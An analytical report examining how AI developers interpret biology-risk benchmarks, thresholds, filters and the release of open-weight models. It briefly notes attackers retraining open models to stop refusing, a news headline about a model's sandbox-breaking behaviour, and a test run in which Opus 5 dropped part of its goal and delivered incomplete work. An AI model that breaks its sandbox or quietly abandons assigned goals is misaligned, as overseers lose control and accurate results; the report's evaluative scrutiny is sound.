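A question test does not measure a user's manual skill, persistence or ability to ask good questions, or their access to equipment and materials. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say a suitable laboratory is expensive to set up and hard to acquire without anyone noticing.

Some obstacles lie outside the laboratory. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people with sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, far fewer than it could have. David Manheim of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience told Transformer that the cult had not worked out where and how to release the sarin. A test of laboratory troubleshooting would not have measured that weakness.

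Anthropic has since published a harmless example of test scores failing to predict results on a longer project. Opus 5 scored 59% on VCT, compared with 56% for the earlier Mythos 5, and did about as well or slightly better on the company's other automated biology tests. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan a protein-design project meant to produce 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Opus 5 completed neither of its two attempts, and in one it dropped part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs. Anthropic found that Opus 5 could spend hours on elaborate checks of its own work instead of finishing the task.

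This is weak evidence about which model is better, because it comes from only three runs and involves an early version of Opus 5. Anthropic also used the example to support its verdict that Opus 5 was the less capable model. Still, if two models with similar scores can differ this much on a day's work, a score on short questions is a poor guide to who could complete a months-long project.

The omissions can also make a test understate the danger. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2026 that its automated tests are necessarily limited and may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive. VCT, for example, does not measure whether a model helps with logistics or keeps a discouraged user going. A developer that calls a test a weak proxy should therefore accept that the real risk could be higher than the test suggests, as well as lower.

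### The case against, and the dispute over tacit knowledge

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), written from the perspective of VCT's developers, argues that before models could give expert advice, the lack of it was one reason people gave for thinking amateurs were not a threat. Few people can follow the specialist literature, and only a few hundred virologists come from the top programmes. If part of the barrier was that amateurs had no virologist to ask, a test of whether a model can answer like one measures that part quite directly.

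The article calls VCT a "reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability". It accepts that people could question what a high WMDP score means in practice, because that test concentrates on theory, and it presents VCT as the answer to those doubts. A sceptic might also call VCT a proxy, but only for knowledge rather than practical ability.

The article also objects that companies had begun to set thresholds so high that a real virologist would not count as a concern. On Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, for example, a model reached the threshold of concern only if it matched or beat experts on more than 80% of them, or at least 27 of 33. Anthropic does not specify the baseline for each question, but if it was a typical expert's score, a typical expert would match or beat it on about half the questions, or 16 or 17. Opus 4 scored 17, which Anthropic described as well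 below the threshold, so on that assumption the company was reassured by a result that an actual specialist might have got.

SecureBio disputes that a lack of tacit knowledge will stop amateurs. It expects beginners to get far enough to need the kind of troubleshooting advice that VCT tests. In its view, much tacit knowledge is advice that experts could give if asked but have never written down. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting a complete answer to a question and "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces through a search engine.

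Sceptics answer that the most important tacit knowledge is physical, the kind Ho and Berg call somatic. A baker can explain why a loaf collapsed, and a model could learn to do the same, but neither can give a beginner the feel of properly kneaded dough. Ho and Berg doubt that somatic knowledge protects us as much as sceptics think, because virologists who discuss these risks don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They also point out that not all tacit knowledge is physical, so sceptics who relied on tacit knowledge in general as a barrier should worry somewhat more when models pass a test of the part that people can put into words.

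Ho and Berg make a similar reply about equipment. They say that many people already have access to laboratories, and that a well-equipped one may not be necessary. They also quote a sceptic, Norwood, who argues that repeated real-world testing is unavoidable. That is a serious obstacle, but it partly supports SecureBio's side, because every failed attempt raises the kind of question that VCT contains. The more attempts a project needs, the more useful a good troubleshooter is, as long as the person doing the work can carry out the advice.

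The dispute therefore depends on how many failures come from wrong decisions and how many from poor manual skill. Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear advantage for novices with models, but the later reanalysis found that many of them had gone wrong in planning, so the trial fully supports neither side. Anthropic's position has shifted slightly towards SecureBio's. In February 2026, after more than a dozen specialists had questioned Opus 4.6, the company said that the model might reduce certain tacit-knowledge barriers, although it judged the overall help to be below its higher threshold.

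### What happens to the evidence when everything passes

Once nearly every model passes a test, a pass hardly changes the estimated chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model would pass 99% of the time and a harmless one 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds of danger by 99 ÷ 20, or about 5, which raises a 10% chance to 35%. If harmless models improve until they pass 95% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 99 ÷ 95, or about 1.04, and the 10% chance rises to 10.4%.

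The argument now depends on whatever justified the original 10%. A developer can fairly say that the pass is not evidence of danger, but concluding that the model is therefore safe treats a lack of information as evidence of safety.

The reasoning can also be circular. To know that harmless models pass 95% of the time, a developer needs independent evidence that those models are harmless. If it calls the test weak because harmless models pass it, and calls the models harmless because the test is weak, it has no evidence for either claim. The laboratory trial provides some independent evidence, but only about mid-2025 models and only against a large effect. The absence of attacks is weaker evidence, because few people attempt them and developers have had safeguards in place.

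A developer whose model passes for the first time doesn't know whether harmless models pass 20% or 95% of the time. Suppose it thinks the two are equally likely. After the pass, the chance that the 95% figure is right rises from 50% to 77%, but the chance that the model is dangerous also rises, from 10% to 16%. A surprising pass should therefore make the developer both doubt the test and worry more about the model, rather than draw only the more convenient conclusion that the test is flawed.

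### When is a new interpretation a correction?

The easiest thing to check about a caveat is its date. If a developer published it before its models reached a threshold, it can't be a reaction to the result. A later caveat may still be true. Anthropic said in February 2026 that failing to rule out a danger is different from showing that it exists, which is true as a matter of logic whenever it is said. But a late claim about biology, such as how much manual skill matters, needs new evidence.

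Calling the tests mere proxies may also undermine the reassurance a developer once drew from low scores. If the knowledge tested is necessary for harm but not sufficient, the developer has been consistent, because a low score was reassuring and a high one doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous. If the developer now says that the knowledge is irrelevant to real attacks, it should acknowledge that low scores never showed its earlier models were safe.

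The developer's next steps also help show whether it made a sound correction or moved the standard. After a sound correction, it names the evidence that will replace the test, says what result would worry it, and remains at least as cautious in the meantime. It is more likely to be moving the standard if the new threshold is harder for a model to reach, is introduced as models approach the old one, and allows weaker safeguards.

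| Change by Anthropic | Timing | Effect on caution | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped using LAB-Bench to rule out danger | Before a model met the threshold | More cautious | Correction |
| Called VCT saturated | After several models had passed | Stronger safeguards for Opus 4 followed | Correction, though late |
| Called 80% on the virology tasks "notable" | After several models had passed | None, as safeguards were in place | Mostly wording, but less checkable |
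| Cut the worrying number of critical failures in its virology protocol trial from 4.5 to 1.8 | Before a published result met the old threshold | Less cautious | Defensible, but closest to moving the standard |

Readers could judge the change to the protocol trial more easily if Anthropic reported results against both the old and new thresholds. It did something similar in July 2026 with a task on designing RNA sequences. It added two new measures that it found were better at separating recent models, but kept applying its original benchmarks to the original scores. The figures in *Section 2* imply that Mythos Preview crossed the protocol trial's old threshold but not the new one, and reporting both results would have shown this directly.

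## How differently did companies act on similar scores?

Companies drew different conclusions from similar scores, sometimes even about two of their own models. In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biological risk. In August it rated gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, below High, although the two models fell on the same side of the expert baselines on three question sets. The leading companies' policies set out what a dangerous model would require, but left each company to decide when a test result meant a model was dangerous.

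### The companies side by side

| Company | Tests reported | Result against experts | Verdict | Safeguards | What took over from passed tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | VCT, virology tasks, sequence design (July 2026) | Above on VCT, 59% (July 2026) | Treated as past the novice threshold, below the expert one (Sept 2026) | Filters for the public, vetted access for biologists (Nov 2026) | Timed trials with expert teams (Nov 2026) |
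| OpenAI | Four question sets (Oct 2026) | Above on VCT, about 61% (Nov 2026) | High (Oct 2026) | Filters for the public, vetted access for biologists (Oct 2026) | Experiment prediction, simulated laboratory (Nov 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | VCT, LAB-Bench (Nov 2025) | Above every virologist on VCT (April 2026) | Below the alert threshold (Nov 2025) | Kept as a precaution (Nov 2025) | Red-teaming by specialists (Nov 2025) |
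| Meta | Some, for Llama 4 (June 2025) | Level on VCT's text questions (2026) | | Public weights (2026) | |
| Alibaba | None published (June 2025) | Above on ABC-Bench (2026) | None published (June 2025) | Public weights (Aug 2025) | |
| DeepSeek | None published (June 2025) | | None published (June 2025) | Public weights (Aug 2025) | |
| Mistral, xAI | None published (June 2025) | | None published (June 2025) | | |

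SecureBio measured the VCT results for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's result is for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the rest of its row describes the older Gemini 3 Pro. Meta's result is for its Code World Model.

The June 2025 entries come from Ho and Berg, who surveyed eight developers. Anthropic had described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had described four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind's evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's of Llama 4 were less comprehensive. To Ho and Berg's knowledge, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not said whether they tested for biological risk. A line or two about methods and results was enough for an evaluation to count as described. The survey predates every 2026 model, so it can't show what these companies test now.

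A developer's silence doesn't mean its model is weak. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, for example, comfortably outscored the experts on ABC-Bench. Outsiders can use such tests to measure a model's ability, but not to learn how its developer would respond to a worrying result.

### Why OpenAI released gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. OpenAI protects ChatGPT agent mainly by filtering what passes between the agent and its user and by banning accounts, which it can't do when a model runs on someone else's computer. OpenAI acknowledged that attackers could retrain the gpt-oss models to stop refusing harmful requests, and that it could not add protections or withdraw access after release.

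Some protection remains when a model's weights are released. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss-120b's training data, so the model should start with less knowledge of it. Because an attacker could try to train the model on the missing material, OpenAI also tested a version it had retrained, as a skilled and well-funded attacker might, to comply with unsafe requests, browse the web and draw on specialist biology data.

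| Test | Expert baseline | gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's virology set | Average, 40% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge set | 80th percentile, 63% | Above |
| | Consensus, 80% | Not above |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Median, 42% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile, 36.4% | Below |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained version did not reach High. The model was strong on written biology questions but fell short on complex protocol troubleshooting. It also couldn't process images, which limits its use in a laboratory.

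ChatGPT agent had shown the same pattern on the first three tests a month earlier, yet OpenAI rated it High. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if one compares the models with o3. The agent beat o3 on ProtocolQA, while gpt-oss-120b did not. SecureBio also found the retrained gpt-oss-120b less reliable and less thorough than o3 across its own tests. OpenAI may have set its threshold somewhere between o3 and the agent, but none of its expert baselines corresponds to that level, so a reader could not have predicted either decision from the baselines alone.

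A High rating would also have constrained OpenAI much more for gpt-oss-120b than for the agent. For the agent, it meant using filters that OpenAI had been developing for over a year. For gpt-oss-120b, it would probably have meant no release, because the filters couldn't go with the weights. OpenAI therefore had a stronger motive to give gpt-oss-120b a low rating, even though a mistaken release couldn't be undone. Testing a version like one an attacker might make was a serious attempt to deal with this, and stricter than testing only the released model. Still, OpenAI had rated the agent High as a precaution, and an irreversible release calls for at least as much caution.

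OpenAI also argued that the release would not significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. It first compared gpt-oss-120b mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. Partway through the testing, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and another open model, Kimi K2, came out and proved competitive with the retrained gpt-oss-120b. On at least one test, the competing models had neither web access nor the extra training, so a fairer comparison would probably have raised their scores and supported OpenAI's conclusion.

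The weakness of this argument is that any developer can use it, so open models could pass any threshold in small steps. OpenAI also relied on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and neither company had published a biological evaluation by that June. gpt-oss-120b looked unremarkable next to those models, but no developer had publicly judged that level to be safe.

Outside reviewers from SecureBio and the evaluation group METR, along with the researcher Daniel Kang, examined how OpenAI created the attacker's version. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. In one of the rejected recommendations, the reviewers suggested dropping ProtocolQA from OpenAI's thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that ProtocolQA gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap.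 Keeping the test also helped the case for release, since gpt-oss-120b had scored below the experts on it. But the model also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, so dropping ProtocolQA might not have changed the verdict.

Protection against misuse of an open model has to come mostly from outside the model. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have urged the US government to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Suppliers would check the requested sequences and verify that the customer was legitimate, regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer had used. The proposal had not become law by November 2026.

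### Two Claude models, two sets of filters

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strict biology and cybersecurity filters. Claude Mythos has looser filters, and organisations must apply for access. OpenAI does something similar with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6, which have the same weights.

In July 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 to the public with lighter biology filters than Fable 5, although Opus 5 had done slightly better on VCT than Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, asked why Fable needed the stricter filters if Opus did not. Anthropic's answer was that Opus 5 managed long projects badly, as in the protein-design task it failed to finish. Thezvi was unconvinced, arguing that a competent user would notice the model wasting time and correct it or start again. That objection is fair for a test in which the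 model worked unattended, since an attacker might supervise it closely.

Anthropic's later choices suggest that it gave VCT scores little weight. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Opus 5 answers the biology requests that Fable 5.2 blocks. Anthropic evidently considers Opus 5 the safer model for such requests, even though it scored higher on the VCT than Mythos 5. Anthropic treated its successor, Opus 5.5, more strictly. It found in September 2026 that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its evaluations, and gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable.

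The strictness of the filters has changed more than the scores have. In August 2026, Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘Access versus catastrophe’*), while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. If the two cuts compound, Fable now blocks roughly 9 biology requests for every 100 it would have blocked at first. This estimate is rough because the two figures may come from different mixes of requests.

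Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. If so, most of the requests that Fable 5.2 no longer blocks were harmless, and biologists gained access with little loss of safety. Anthropic also announced wider vetted access for biomedical research in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Outsiders can count how often a filter blocks them, but they would find it much harder to check how many dangerous requests it now lets through.

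### What a pass was supposed to trigger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said in advance what would follow if a model reached a capability threshold, but none of them made this response automatic when a model passed a particular test. OpenAI calls its test cutoffs "indicative thresholds", and its advisory group reviews the evidence as a whole. At Anthropic, specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment on them, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Reaching Google DeepMind's alert threshold leads only to further evaluation.

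There is a good case for this discretion, because a fixed threshold is only as reliable as the test it uses. If beating the average virologist on VCT had automatically triggered ASL-3, the standard would have applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 as well as Opus 4. If the trigger had been fivefold uplift in the planning trial, it would have applied to no model.

The cost of discretion is that a company can decide what a result means after seeing it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that would make this easier to detect. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Among other things, the standard asks whether a developer's report

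- states which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out;
- says what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance;
- gives the time allowed for interpreting the results before deployment;
- describes any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

The gpt-oss card does fairly well on the first point, since it gives a numerical expert baseline for four of its five biology tests. It doesn't explain how many of those baselines a model must pass to count as High, which readers would need to know to compare gpt-oss-120b with ChatGPT agent. McCaslin and colleagues note that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or the company's judgement. A company could meet every item and still set its thresholds too high.

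### Anthropic's policy after February 2026

Under Anthropic's earlier policy, an inconclusive test result could oblige the company to apply stronger safeguards, because a model needed them unless it was well short of the threshold. The February 2026 rewrite, which also ended the automatic pause, relies more on a judgement of overall risk. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, in which it considers the abilities of all its models together with the threats and the protections in place. The system card for a new model describes how that model changes that assessment. Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis only if the model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

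Anthropic considered Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in biology. It gave the model five automated biology tests, with no uplift trial and no questioning by experts. It applied the protections for the novice threshold without being certain that the model had reached it, as it later did with Opus 5. According to the model's card, whether a model has crossed a threshold becomes "less load-bearing" once protections are in place.

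This is a reasonable use of limited effort, because another VCT score would not have changed what Anthropic did with Sonnet 5. It also makes the safety case depend mainly on the protections. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported a serious gap in them. The company's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, or about 400,000 a day. No biology test of the model could have revealed this gap. Contractors are easier to identify than members of the public, so these exchanges were probably less dangerous than the same number of public ones.

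Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, in its August 2026 Risk Report, and downgraded its February verdict. That counts in favour of the new format, which covers protections as well as capabilities and so gives the company a place to report such failures. However, Anthropic keeps changing its policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists several revisions since the previous report, including new thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research, and new rules on redaction and the review of the reports. Each change may be an improvement, but a company that can revise its standards between reports is less bound by them.

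### Can a company judge its own model?

Anthropic decided in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, the threshold for help with novel weapons, and the decision depended heavily on the company's judgement. Teams of experts had 16 hours to work with the model on difficult scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Assuming eight-hour days, that is about seven and a half times as long as the teams had. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how novel its ideas were.

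In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Thezvi agreed with this verdict but described such decisions as "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have changed the outcome. That is difficult to answer because the time saved rose by almost 80% from one model to the next, while feasibility stayed low. If the next model saved 25 days and its best report scored 4 out of 10, nobody outside Anthropic could say whether it had crossed the threshold. In September, Anthropic said it held the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

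Companies can reply that outsiders also test their models. Help Net Security names the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as testers of the model behind Mythos 5.2, though at least some of METR's work was on automated AI research, not biology. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra is a clearer example of an outside biology test that led to a change. With OpenAI's filters switched off, previous pre-release models had refused every request in a sensitive test about DNA order screening. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of them. After it reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all.

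The fault was in a backup layer, since every version with its full safeguards had refused the requests. The backup matters because someone might get past the filters, and because OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. OpenAI's own tests might have caught the problem eventually, but SecureBio reported it more than two weeks before the release. SecureBio could only advise OpenAI, which decided what to fix and when to release the model.

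### SecureBio as test maker and assessor

SecureBio is not fully independent of the tests it uses. It wrote the question sets in its own assessments and supplied OpenAI's virology set. It reviewed OpenAI's method for gpt-oss and then tested the resulting model. Two of the eight people who wrote the STREAM standard work at SecureBio.

This arrangement is practical because the people who wrote a test know best how to run it and can keep the questions private. SecureBio's restrained verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra also suggests that it doesn't exaggerate danger to promote its tests.

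A single organisation's mistakes can affect several supposedly separate pieces of evidence. If VCT's answer keys contain errors, or its questions miss an important skill, an assessment by SecureBio will probably have the same flaw. SecureBio controls both the test and the expert baseline it is compared with. It first announced a baseline of 22.1%, but its December 2026 chart shows 21.6%, a change too small to affect any verdict. A second assessor with its own questions and experts would be a better check than a second run of VCT.

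Governments may provide more independent testing. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports that the government is providing £100 million and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Companies whose models the lab might test could therefore provide up to two-thirds of its funding.

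### Secrecy and audit rules

Developers withhold some results because the details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, and recommend that a developer give the sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement in its own report. Readers would then be trusting that body as well as the company that wants to release the model. Secrecy is a poor excuse for many of the gaps, since a company can say which result would have changed its decision without describing any laboratory steps.

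Some outside rules already apply. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework that sets out how it assesses and reduces severe risks under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for much stronger rules. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that he proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and that regulators should be able to block a model's release or even a company's internal use of it. Under his proposal, independent evaluators would also work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.

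Evaluators with that kind of access might have noticed sooner that the contractor filters were off. Giving a regulator the power to block releases would also remove the conflict of interest that OpenAI faced with gpt-oss-120b, when it both wanted to release the model and decided the model's rating. But the regulator would need a standard to apply, so it would have to answer the question that thezvi put to Anthropic about which result is bad enough to stop a model.
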